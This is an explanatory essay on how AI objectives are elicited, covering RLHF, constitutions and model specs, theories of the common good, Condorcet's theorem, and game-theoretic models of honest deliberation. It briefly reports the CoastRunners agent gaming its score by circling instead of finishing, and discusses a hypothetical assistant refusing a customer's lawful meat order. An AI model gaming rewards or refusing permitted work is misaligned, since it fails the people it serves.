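# Eliciting an AI system's objective through public deliberation when preferences are private

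## What does it mean to elicit an AI system's objective, and in what sense are preferences private?

An AI system's objective is what its makers build or train it to pursue. It may be a formula, a score learned from people's judgements, or a set of written principles. When a system acts for many people, its makers cannot work out a suitable objective from their own views alone, because much of what matters is in other people's heads. Elicitation means getting people to express their preferences, values or judgements, through surveys, votes, interviews or the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer. Public deliberation is a more demanding form of elicitation, in which affected people, or a sample of them, discuss a matter and give each other reasons before a decision.

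Political philosophers have long argued about whether the common good, meaning what serves the members of a community together, exists before citizens discuss it or comes out of the discussion. Economists have treated preferences as information that only individuals hold, and have asked when those individuals will reveal it honestly. For example, everybody on a street benefits from its lamps whether or not they pay, so a resident who expects to be billed in proportion to how much she says she values the lamps has a reason to understate that value.

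### Three ways to give a system an objective

The designer can write the objective down. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learning system improves by trial and error, the objective is a number called the reward, and the system adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of it as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. This one-line rule roughly captures what the owner wants. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds it settles on heating the room when the room is cold, because that behaviour earned more points.

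Most objectives are hard to write down. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a racing game called CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but they had rewarded the score, which was measurable, and the agent collected points by going round in circles and never finished. Nobody has even a bad formula for how a system should answer questions about bereavement or a difficult landlord.

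Developers therefore turned to people's comparisons, reasoning that most people can recognize the better of two answers even when they could not write it themselves. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers consistently with those choices. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.

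Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If y scores 2 and z scores 1, the probability that a person picks y is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. In training, developers start with people's choices and look for the scores that make those choices most likely. To do this, they minimize a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. When y scores 1 more than z, a person who picks y adds a penalty of 0.31 and a person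 who picks z adds 1.31, so repeated choices that the model considered unlikely cause the scores to change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit, a standard economic model of choice between two options, and warns that pooling comparisons from people who differ creates additional problems.

The formula allows people to choose against their own preference sometimes, but only at random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the general version, Boltzmann rationality, in which a number β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either of two answers, and as β grows, they come closer to picking the better one every time. No value of β describes someone who picks z because she hopes to steer the system, or because her supervisor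 will read her answers. If such people take part, the scores are fitted to their answers as though they were sincere.

The third way is to put the objective into words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and the associated training technique is constitutional AI. As Lambert describes it, developers have a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a principle, such as one about encouraging violence, and then train it on the revised answers. Next, a model instead of a person judges which of two answers fits the principle better, and training continues as in RLHF. People contribute their judgement mainly by writing the principles, whereas RLHF requires thousands of human judgements. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one comparison costs a dollar or more when a person makes it and under a cent when an AI model does.

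In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long text that explains the reasons behind them, because it expects reasons to carry over to unfamiliar situations better than rules alone. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, describes intended behaviour but does not specify a training method. Since October 2026 it has had five headings, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

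A company can hold the common good as its purpose and still decline to make it the AI system's objective. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a ranked chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argued that it would otherwise end up adjudicating morality at a very broad level.

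### Following an objective and choosing one

All of these are ways of getting an objective into a system. Gabriel separates this technical part of aligning AI with human values from the normative part, which is deciding what the objective should be. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that RLHF is not necessarily democratic just because it uses many people's answers, and that a constitution is not necessarily handed down by experts. Experts can decide what goes into the comparison data, and affected people can draft a constitution. Both techniques implement norms, which are implicit in many individual judgements in RLHF and explicit in a constitution, but neither technique settles whose norms they should be.

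Learning from behaviour does not settle this normative question. Gabriel argues that in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward from what it observes people doing, someone still has to choose whose behaviour goes into the data and whether to leave out people who behave appallingly. Greater intelligence does not settle the question either. OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but holds that it does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

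The two parts are not fully independent, however. Gabriel doubts that engineers can build a value-neutral system first and add the values later. A method that maximises a reward fits easily with moral theories on which we should maximise happiness. It is less clear how to make it respect rights, which are supposed to hold even when violating them would increase total happiness.

For now, the companies mostly settle the normative part themselves. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Steingrüber and Baum examine the case for letting affected people decide instead, which rests partly on the worry that the current arrangement imposes some people's values on others.

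### What a preference is about

A company that wanted to defer to everyone's preferences would still have to say which preferences it meant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Welfare preferences concern outcomes only as they affect the person's own welfare. All-things-considered preferences concern what is best overall, including moral and social considerations. Elicited preferences are those a given technique draws out, and they may match either of the other two kinds or neither.

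Their example is a survey that asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. They suppose most users would say yes. The answers would be decent evidence about the users' immediate welfare, but poor evidence about what those users think such a model should be allowed to do, because they were not asked to consider the writers.

People who compare answers for RLHF are often trying to apply a standard the developer gave them, such as which answer is more helpful or less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the results goodness-of-a-kind judgements. A dog show judge makes the same sort of judgement, and may rank a dog first without wanting to own one. A developer who treats these comparisons as a record of what the labellers want for themselves, or for the world, is therefore misinterpreting them.

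An alternative to asking people what they prefer is to infer it from their choices. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, contrasts them with ideal preferences, the ones people would have if they were rational and informed, and collects reasons why the two differ. Circumstances limit what people can choose, and people who have lived with few options may adapt their desires to fit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a rule of favouring simpler explanations cannot distinguish a person who pursues her preferences from one who systematically acts against them, since the two can behave identically. Hardly anyone believes the second kind of person exists, but ruling her out requires an assumption that the observer cannot get from watching behaviour.

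### Four senses of "private"

Someone has to ask people about their preferences, and how well asking works depends on why those preferences were private. For example, a city that wants an AI system to plan its night buses might ask residents what they need.

A nurse who finishes work at three in the morning knows what a bus at that hour is worth to her. The city's planners don't, but she has no reason to hide it from them. Her preference is private only in the sense that she alone knows it. To learn it, the city has to reach her, ask questions she can answer, and let her raise things the questionnaire's author didn't think of.

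Another resident would like the bus to pass his door. He guesses that the system gives weight to need, so he exaggerates and writes that he will lose his job without it. A different rule for turning reports into routes might help, if exaggerating gained him nothing under it. More careful questions will not help, because he already understood the question. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that give people the right incentives.

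A third resident supports a bus stop beside a hostel for former prisoners, but everyone else on the street seems to be against it, so she tells the city that she is too. Social scientists call this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a preference one does not hold because of what others would think or do. She wants to stay on good terms with her neighbors, not to get a better bus route. A secret ballot, or a survey whose answers can't be traced to her, would protect her. Secrecy doesn't help with the man with the endangered job, and if anything makes his story harder to check.

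The fourth resident has never considered whether he would rather walk ten minutes to a frequent bus or two minutes to a rare one. If pressed, he will give an answer, though perhaps a different one next week, because he has no preference to reveal yet. This may be normal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and Li cites experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference cannot accommodate. Lambert adds that preferences can shift while a person labels a long series of examples, which developers nonetheless treat as independent. The fourth resident needs information, time and a chance to hear what other people think, and discussion can provide all three. The danger is that whoever chooses the information also helps form the preference that the city then records as his.

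The planners can't easily tell the four apart, because each resident hands in a completed form. The remedies also conflict. An open meeting might be what the fourth resident needs to make up his mind, but the third is less likely to say what she thinks there than anywhere else.

### What counts as deliberation

An opinion poll records what people think when asked, usually one person at a time, and decides nothing. A vote makes a decision by a fixed rule, and voters don't have to give reasons. In a consultation, an organisation invites comments but makes the decision itself. OpenAI consults when it collects public criticism of the Model Spec, and Anthropic consulted when it sought comments on its constitution from outside experts in fields such as law and theology. In deliberation, participants give reasons to each other, not only to the organiser, while those reasons can still change what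 they want. RLHF is closest to a poll, because the standard method needs only each person's choice and no exchange of reasons. Unlike poll answers, though, those choices go straight into training.

Real procedures mix these elements. Organisers may choose an assembly's members by lot (sortition), let them deliberate for a weekend and finish with a vote, and the company that paid for it may still treat the outcome as advice. Steingrüber and Baum count voting, sortition and deliberation among the procedures that can be democratic if people carry them out properly, but this leaves open how much such an assembly would decide. The word "deliberative" can also mislead, because OpenAI has used a method called "deliberative alignment" to train its reasoning models to refer to written policies, and it involves no discussion among members of the public.

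## Must the common good be worked out by the public, or may a designer assume it?

Suppose the city with the night buses drops its questionnaire. The planners decide that the common good in transport is the shortest average wait, and they build the AI system to minimise waiting time. They might be right, but whether they were entitled to decide this alone depends partly on what the common good is. Philosophers give two broad kinds of answer. On a substantive account, the common good consists of things a person could identify without consulting anybody, such as public safety or clean water. On a procedural account, it is whatever a fair procedure among the members of the community yields, so there is nothing for the planners to know until the residents have gone through the procedure.

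*The Common Good*, Waheed Hussain and Margaret Kohn's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mostly covers substantive accounts, which define the common good as the interests that members of a community share and the facilities they maintain to serve those interests, such as courts, parks and roads. For Aristotle, the shared interest was in living the best kind of life together. For the American philosopher John Rawls, it was in equal basic liberties and a fair chance at the more attractive positions in society. The common good differs from total welfare. A utilitarian adds up pleasures and pains wherever they occur, whereas people have obligations to the common good because of their relationship with one another, as a family does to the home it shares. The planners' average wait looks more like a welfare total than a common good.

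Substantive accounts of the common good also differ. On communal conceptions, citizens set aside their private and sectional interests and ask what serves them all as citizens, much as a family whose house is on fire tries to save the house without arguing over whose bedroom to save first. Distributive conceptions start from groups with competing claims and add a principle for settling them. Rawls's difference principle, for example, permits inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. A designer who assumes "the common good" still has to choose between these conceptions, since the communal view might give the city a trunk network that keeps its hospitals staffed, while the difference principle might send the same buses to the district whose residents have least.

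### Discovering the common good or making it

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of what people privately want, from the general will, which concerns only their common interest. His chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* describes a kind of arithmetic in which the pluses and minuses of the private wills cancel and the general will remains. For example, if three farmers all want a well, but one wants it at the north end of the village, one wants it at the south end, and one doesn't mind, the preferences for north and south cancel and the shared wish for a well remains.

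Rousseau thought of voting as a way to discover the common good. Each citizen votes on whether a law conforms to the general will, not on whether he likes it, and Rousseau concluded that a citizen who loses the vote was mistaken about the general will. He can be mistaken only if there is already a right answer, so on this reading the common good exists before the vote. Discussion plays little part. Rousseau claimed that well-informed citizens would always decide well if they had "no communication one with another", and he took long debates as a sign that particular interests had gained the upper hand.

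Rousseau believed that the common good could be discovered, but he denied that even a wise designer could assume it without a vote. He gave a large role to a legislator, whom he compared to the engineer who invents a machine, because the public wants what is good for it but often fails to see what that is. In his view, the legislator may draft laws but has no right to enact them, since nobody can be sure that one person's will matches the general will until the people have voted on it freely.

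Rousseau also restricted what the people could vote on. The general will makes rules that come from everyone and apply to everyone, and it has no authority to judge a particular person or case. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) raises a related worry that developers who train AI on preference data turn many one-off choices into rules for all future cases. Someone who compares answers for RLHF is judging particular cases, not voting on a law in Rousseau's sense.

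The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made a similar contrast famous in *The Market and the Forum* (1986). A shopper chooses among things that affect mainly her, so she need not justify her choice. A citizen chooses among outcomes that also affect other people, and Elster thought it a mistake to settle such choices by adding up private wants, as a market does. In the forum, people argue and may change what they want. Elster still judged the forum by its decisions, and he doubted that discussion is worthwhile merely because it improves those who take part. He also warned that a group may agree out of conformity and that a little discussion may do more harm than none.

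In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked more of the forum. Under his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. No actual meeting includes everyone affected or continues until the arguments run out, so an actual agreement is only fallible evidence of what people could agree to. But that possible agreement is the final standard, so there is no separate fact about the common good that everyone in an ideal discussion might miss. One might say that people use real discussion to try to discover which norms an ideal discussion would make valid.

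Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, described an ideal deliberative procedure in more detail. Its participants are free, in that only the results of their discussion and its preconditions bind them. They have to give reasons for their proposals, and they are equals, so nobody's existing power or wealth affects their chance to contribute. They look for an agreement that all of them find persuasive, and vote if they can't reach one. The common good consists of the interests that survive this process, so deliberation creates it. A resident might arrive wanting a bus past his own door, find that he cannot offer this to anyone else as a reason, and either drop the demand or turn it into a claim about people who can't walk far.

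Cohen derives substantive principles from the ideal procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that equals need not accept as a reason that some people's interests count for less, and he considers the difference principle a natural expression of that constraint. By imagining the procedure, a designer can work out whatever follows from equality alone, but on Cohen's account the rest of the common good does not exist until people have talked. She could reject a timetable that neglects a district because its residents are poor, but she could not tell which wants the residents would drop after hearing from the nurse on the night shift, or which reasons they would accept from each other.

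The American philosopher David Estlund asks people who think only the fairness of a procedure matters why they wouldn't toss a coin, since a coin treats everyone equally. People who find this absurd presumably think that discussion, unlike a coin, responds to reasons, and therefore that some decisions are better than others before anyone decides. Estlund argues that a democratic decision can be legitimate even when it is wrong, because it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right. Dai applies this view to AI.

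### Principles that people can accept as fair

People who work on AI often invoke the common good without taking a side in this dispute. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good*, compared several codes of ethics and found that some promised to benefit all of humanity and others "as many people as possible", without explaining how to handle conflicts between values. "AI for social good" projects tended to define the good by field, such as health or education, or by partner, such as a charity or a government. Berendt wants researchers to ask who defined the problem they are about to solve.

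Berendt is suspicious of purely substantive accounts because anyone can deny a value that someone else declares beyond question. The authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century all claimed to act for some common good. This history shows how easily rulers abuse such claims, but it doesn't make the value of clean water a matter of opinion. Berendt also thinks that procedures need some substantive content. A society that lets people decide anything may let them abolish the procedure itself, which is why some constitutions contain clauses that no majority can remove.

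Gabriel proposes that designers look for principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. A designer who had found the true theory still could not expect to persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it. One place to look for fair principles is where existing views overlap. Some people support human rights because they believe life is sacred and others because such rights reduce harm, and they need not settle who is correct. The overlap is widest for rights not to be harmed, which limit what a system may do but don't give it an aim. Rights to healthcare or education would, but fewer people agree on those rights.

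Gabriel also suggests asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. A designer could do this alone, without consulting the public. Gabriel expects that such people would want safe systems and, more tentatively, that they would want human control and some priority for the worst off. The experiments in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) tested something similar with real participants. Participants who did not know their own position in a group were more likely than those who did to want an AI assistant to help the worst-off member. This fits Gabriel's expectation about the worst off, but the participants were choosing between principles that the researchers had written.

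*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) puts more weight on procedure. It argues that developers should align AI systems with principles that come out of fair processes. Developers often want a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper objects that these standards give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and ignore the need to justify the system's conduct to the people it affects. For example, if an assistant writes a landlord's letter to a tenant, the landlord's intentions can't justify the letter to the tenant.

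To make the procedure fair, however, whoever runs it must start with some view of what makes a claim strong. The AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The nurse's claim would then count for more than that of a man who would merely like a stop outside his house.

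### The case from better outcomes

Steingrüber and Baum ask what would justify letting affected people decide, and they begin with moral disagreement. If designers knew for certain what an AI system ought to do, they could justify its constraints by showing that these were correct. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anybody would find it. A system also has to respect laws and manners (for example, about standing still in the middle of an escalator), and people weigh these against morality differently. Designers therefore can't show that their constraints are correct, which leaves a justificatory gap. Advocates of democratic alignment hope to fill it with a political justification, namely that the people affected had a say.

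The gap alone doesn't show that giving the public a say would fill it. One argument that it would is that people know their own lives, while experts have biases that may put some groups at a disadvantage. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible, but say that its advocates must estimate how biased the experts would be, show that the public would do better, and address cases where people seem to have voted against their own interests.

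A different claim is that large groups are better at finding the truth. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about this in 1785. If voters choose between two options independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. For an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p:

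P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Three voters who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority about 57% of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 84%, and with 1,001 it exceeds 99.9%. If each voter is right less than 50% of the time, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. At 45%, for example, 101 voters reach the right answer only about 16% of the time.

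Steingrüber and Baum point out that real electorates almost never meet these conditions. Some versions of the theorem have weaker ones. Discussion directly threatens independence. Suppose the 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time form three blocs of roughly equal size, and everyone in a bloc votes as its leader does. The majority is then right about 57% of the time, as if only three people had voted. If one bloc contains more than half the voters, the majority is right only 55% of the time. Rousseau similarly complained that once factions form, there are only as many votes as there are associations. If a state had to have factions, he wanted many of them, of equal size.

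Discussion can also make people better informed. But if it raised each person's chance of being right from 55% to 60% while merging them into three blocs, the majority would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 84% without discussion.

Advocates of expert rule can use the theorem too. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority in about 92% of cases, which makes them more reliable than the 101 ordinary voters but less reliable than the 1,001. The theorem supports neither side unless we know how competent the voters are, and there is no agreed way to check this for moral questions. It also assumes that a right answer exists. Steingrüber and Baum note that this is in tension with the case for democratic alignment, which started from doubt about whether such answers exist.

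### The case from coercion

Steingrüber and Baum see more promise in an argument that doesn't depend on results. A system that enforces values its users reject may coerce them, and perhaps only a democratic decision could make that coercion legitimate. They focus on coercion rather than authority because most of these systems issue no commands. For example, a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed limits how fast its owner can travel without ordering the owner to slow down. The argument needs four claims, and Steingrüber and Baum find problems with each.

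The argument first requires that an AI system's constraints can coerce people. The coercion would be indirect, but so is the coercion of someone who controls a partner's bank account. Whether a particular refusal coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. An assistant that refuses to order meat coerces its user no more than a vegan supermarket does, provided she can easily shop elsewhere. She could not if that assistant became the standard way to buy food. The argument is therefore weak for one chatbot among many and much stronger for the city's buses, since residents cannot switch to another municipal network. Alternatives also don't help people who never chose the system, such as the landlord's tenant.

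The coercion must also be unjustified. The usual reason given is that coercion is wrong unless somebody can justify it, and uncertainty removes the obvious justification, that the constraints are correct. A person who is very uncertain about morality can still be sure that coercion is wrong, because people can be surer of some moral claims than of others. A serious difficulty is that designers might be able to justify their choice in another way. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each action, the designer multiplies how good or bad it is on each moral view by the probability that the view is right, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total.

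Suppose a panel of experts gives 80% to a view on which buying meat is harmless and refusing the customer does 10 units of harm, and 20% to a view on which buying meat does 100 units of harm and refusing does none. Buying the meat has an expected harm of 20 and refusing has one of 8, so an assistant that minimizes expected harm refuses, even though the panel thinks the customer is probably doing nothing wrong. If the customer gave only 2% to the view that condemns meat, the same rule would give them the opposite answer. Gabriel objects that people who use such methods still have to convince others who, just as reasonably, assign different probabilities.

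The argument also needs a democratic procedure that can supply the missing justification. Recognisably democratic rules embody values, such as that each vote counts equally and nobody may threaten anybody. Some of the people affected might reasonably reject those rules, and a vote on the rules would need rules of its own, which threatens a regress. Dai's partial answer is that people can dislike a result and still have consented to the process behind it, as voters who lose an election often have. That works where people did consent, but hardly anyone has consented to a procedure for choosing an AI system's objective. The expert-led approach faces the same regress, though, because somebody has to choose the experts by some standard. Both approaches therefore have to assume something, and the equal standing of the people affected is probably the least contentious assumption available.

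A justification that everybody accepts may also lack the detail that a working system needs. People who disagree deeply may agree on very little, and whoever adds the missing detail is imposing values again. Gabriel cites a 2019 analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what the principles meant and to whom they applied.

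The problem continues after a company has adopted its principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who label training data to judges, who have to apply abstract rules to cases where the rules conflict. Two labellers may accept the same principles and still prefer different replies to a worried patient, because one gives more weight to reducing anxiety. Judges usually have to publish their reasons, but labellers generally exercise this discretion unchecked. A majority vote could settle more than a consensus can, for instance by ranking accuracy above reassurance. The outvoted minority would then live under a rule it rejects, and only its consent to the process could justify that rule to it.

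Steingrüber and Baum doubt the remaining claim, that experts cannot avoid the coercion by other means. If several differently aligned systems are available for every purpose, nobody depends on the values of one panel. This remedy suits systems that people choose individually, such as shopping assistants, better than systems they share, such as bus networks.

### Who gets heard, and whether there is a collective will to find

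Steingrüber and Baum's objections concern what a democratic procedure could justify if it worked as intended. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion usually doesn't work as intended. Citing research on American juries, she pointed out that men and people with high-status jobs tended to talk more and have more influence, and that some people are heard more easily than others whatever the merits of their arguments. The philosopher Iris Marion Young added that deliberation rewards a calm, general and assertive way of speaking, which educated people learn and others may not. She also thought that a group looking for its common good under these conditions is likely to adopt the outlook of its most privileged members. Sanders recommended testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to present it as a shared interest,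 and Young wanted storytelling and rhetoric to count alongside argument.

The objection does more damage to procedural accounts than to substantive ones, on which the common good exists independently and a lopsided discussion merely estimates it poorly. If the common good is whatever discussion yields, a lopsided discussion yields a lopsided common good, and the people who lose by it have no further standard to appeal to. Cohen can answer that only a discussion among equals has this authority. In Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he accepts that gross inequalities of power undermine confidence that reasons will prevail. He therefore asks for background conditions, including free expression and limits on anyone's ability to walk away from the outcome. A firm that can cheaply move its investment elsewhere is unlikely to accept what a discussion of labour standards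 concludes, and an AI company that is free to ignore the assembly it consults is in a similar position.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that making political equality a condition of legitimacy leads to a dilemma about how much equality to require. A demanding standard that covered wealth and education would settle many contested questions before anyone deliberated. A modest one, such as equal speaking time, would leave in place most of the advantages that worried Sanders and Young. Cohen's reply therefore defends the ideal better than it defends any particular assembly. People in such an assembly might also not say what they really think.

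Some critics hold that there is no collective will for a designer or an assembly to find. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, draw on the political scientist William Riker and the historian Pierre Rosanvallon for this view, and illustrate it with seven voters. From first to last, four voters rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If each person votes for a favourite, a wins with four votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, b beats a by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, so the preferences alone don't determine what the group wants. The results may also depend on whether the ballot is open or secret, since an open ballot makes voters answerable for their choices.

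Deliberative democrats can accept most of this. In Habermas's model, as Revel and Pénigaud explain it, legitimacy does not depend on finding a will that already exists. People raise problems and reasons informally, in cafés, unions and newspapers. Parliaments and courts turn some of these into binding decisions, which they must justify and citizens can later contest. Revel and Pénigaud add that a gap between the people and those who speak for them is healthy, because a ruler who could claim to embody the people's will perfectly could silence opponents in its name. They want AI summaries of public opinion to guide debate and warn against treating them as decisions.

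This reply is convincing about politics in general, and it also takes away a designer's best excuse, that she merely computed what everybody wanted. It is less helpful when a system starts work, because the system needs an objective while the debate is still going on. That objective can only be provisional, and people need a real opportunity to change it.

### What may experts decide?

If deliberation is valuable because it produces good reasoning, a small, well-informed panel might do it better than the public. The philosopher Cristina Lafont acknowledges that deliberative and democratic ideals can conflict in this way, so anyone who wants both has to explain why deliberation must be democratic. Much of the explanation lies in the disagreement that created the justificatory gap. Even a panel that reasons superbly may have no justification, other than its own confidence, to give a person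 who reasonably starts from different premises.

Unelected people make many controversial decisions that others accept. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, give the examples of public health officials and car designers. They argue that these decisions are acceptable because democratic institutions oversee them indirectly and because the decision-makers can give reasonable justifications, which the people affected can challenge. Schuster and Kilov would rather make AI systems accountable in this way than involve more people in training them. This model is realistic, but it requires a regulator with the power to overrule the designer and a designer who can explain why the system did what it did.

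Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, at least for some uses, with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable. They break the task of setting constraints into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them into a verdict. Experts and the public could share any of these steps. In the night-bus case, residents might name reasons such as getting home safely and sleeping through the noise. Specialists could add one the residents had missed, such as how long drivers can safely work, and the residents could then vote on how much each reason should count. The ballot could also include the planners' average wait as a proposal.

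## Does public deliberation bring private preferences into the open?

The residents will hear one another speak before they vote on how much each reason should count, and their votes will depend partly on what they hear. The nurse may describe her shifts accurately. The man with the endangered job may exaggerate to the meeting as he did on the form, and the supporter of the hostel stop may keep quiet. Game theorists have studied when someone like the man, who cares only about the outcome, would tell a group the truth. Other social scientists have studied people who hold back because of who is listening. Organisers of citizens' panels have mostly measured how much people's preferences change during a discussion.

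### When would someone who wants to win tell the truth?

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) presents an influential model of a committee that talks and then votes. Each member has a private piece of evidence and a private bias, which is how much evidence it takes to persuade that member. The discussion is what economists call "cheap talk", meaning that lying carries no penalty and nobody can check what a speaker says.

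Their example is a jury of three. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each juror sees one clue, which is correct with probability p, where p is greater than one half. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three clues point to guilt, while a strict juror wants to convict if at least one does. Before the verdict, the jurors hold a straw poll in which each reports a clue.

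Suppose everyone knows that two of the jurors are cautious and one is strict, and the strict juror has seen a clue to innocence. If either of the others has also seen a clue to innocence, the cautious pair will acquit whatever he says. His report can change the verdict only if both of them have seen clues to guilt, and in that case he wants a conviction, so he reports guilt. The cautious jurors can work this out, so they stop believing him. Requiring a majority instead of a unanimous verdict makes no difference, because the cautious pair controls the outcome either way.

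Now suppose that nobody knows anyone else's bias and that two votes are enough to convict. A strict juror has again seen a clue to innocence. If the other two are both cautious and have both seen clues to guilt, a lie gets her the conviction she wants. But if the other two are both strict and have both seen clues to innocence, her lie makes them convict someone whom all three clues clear, and not even a strict juror wants that. She does best to tell the truth when the risk of this mistake is at least as large as the chance of the gain:

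(1 − q)² · [p³ + (1 − p)³] ≥ q² · p(1 − p)

Here q is the probability that a given juror is cautious. Given her own clue, the left side is the probability that the lie backfires, and the right side is the probability that it works. If q is 0.6 and clues are right 70% of the time, the left side is about 0.059 and the right side about 0.076, so she lies. If clues are right 80% of the time instead, the figures are about 0.083 and 0.058, and she tells the truth. More accurate clues help because a juror who has seen a clue to innocence then has more reason to think the others have seen one too.

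A member who doesn't know the others' biases can't tell whom a lie would persuade, and this uncertainty keeps her honest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that members who might disagree will share all their evidence only if their biases stay private. A rule that made speakers declare their personal interests first would therefore work against honest debate. In this model, deliberation may fail to reveal both what people want and what they know, because people who have revealed their preferences may lose their reason to be honest about their evidence.

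Requiring unanimity removes the risk that kept the strict juror honest. Every juror can now block a conviction, so she can falsely report guilt, listen to the others, and still vote to acquit if all the clues favour the defendant. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove a general version of this result for choices between two options where one needs a unanimous vote to win. Members can then debate with full honesty only if everyone knows that they would all agree after seeing all the evidence. Such a committee could also debate honestly under any other voting threshold, so in this model unanimity never helps. The proof assumes that members agree about which way each piece of evidence points. Real people often see what they hope to see, which would make honest sharing even harder.

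An assembly that seeks consensus, as Cohen's ideal procedure does before it resorts to a vote, comes close to a unanimity rule and gives its members the same freedom to bluff. Many people expect the opposite, because they think a group that has to convince its last doubter will listen to everyone.

### Minorities, large groups and facts that others can check

*Deliberative democracy or market democracy* (Meirowitz, 2005) gives an example closer to the night buses. A group of townhouse owners must choose between two snow-removal firms that charge the same price per visit. Some owners want clear driveways and others want low bills. Mr Smith wants low bills, and a friend has told him that the rival firm comes less often than the present one. He thinks most of his neighbours want clear driveways, so an honest report would lead them to keep the present firm. So he tells them instead that the rival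 comes three times a day in big storms.

Smith would have told the truth if he had thought that most of his neighbours were like him. Meirowitz's later paper, *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007), shows that truthful debate is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie, if and only if people of every preference type are optimistic that a majority shares their type. They can all reasonably believe this, even though they can't all be right, because someone who knows only her own preference may take it as a sign of what her neighbours want if preferences in that community tend to be similar. A planner who publishes an opinion poll before the meeting could destroy this optimism, since people in the minority would learn that they were outnumbered.

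Meirowitz also finds that truthful debate is easier to sustain in small groups, and that in many reasonable cases a group does better by excluding some people at random. This is an unusual argument for choosing an assembly by lot, because it doesn't rely on cost or the quality of the conversation. *Deliberation and Voting* (Odora, 2025) is more pessimistic about large groups. In Odora's model, there is a correct candidate in some circumstances, while in others the voters disagree. Once the electorate is large enough, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule. Meirowitz found settings in which honesty remains an equilibrium at every group size, so whether large groups can debate truthfully depends on how people's interests conflict. Neither model gives much support to the idea that a national debate before a national vote would bring out what everyone knows.

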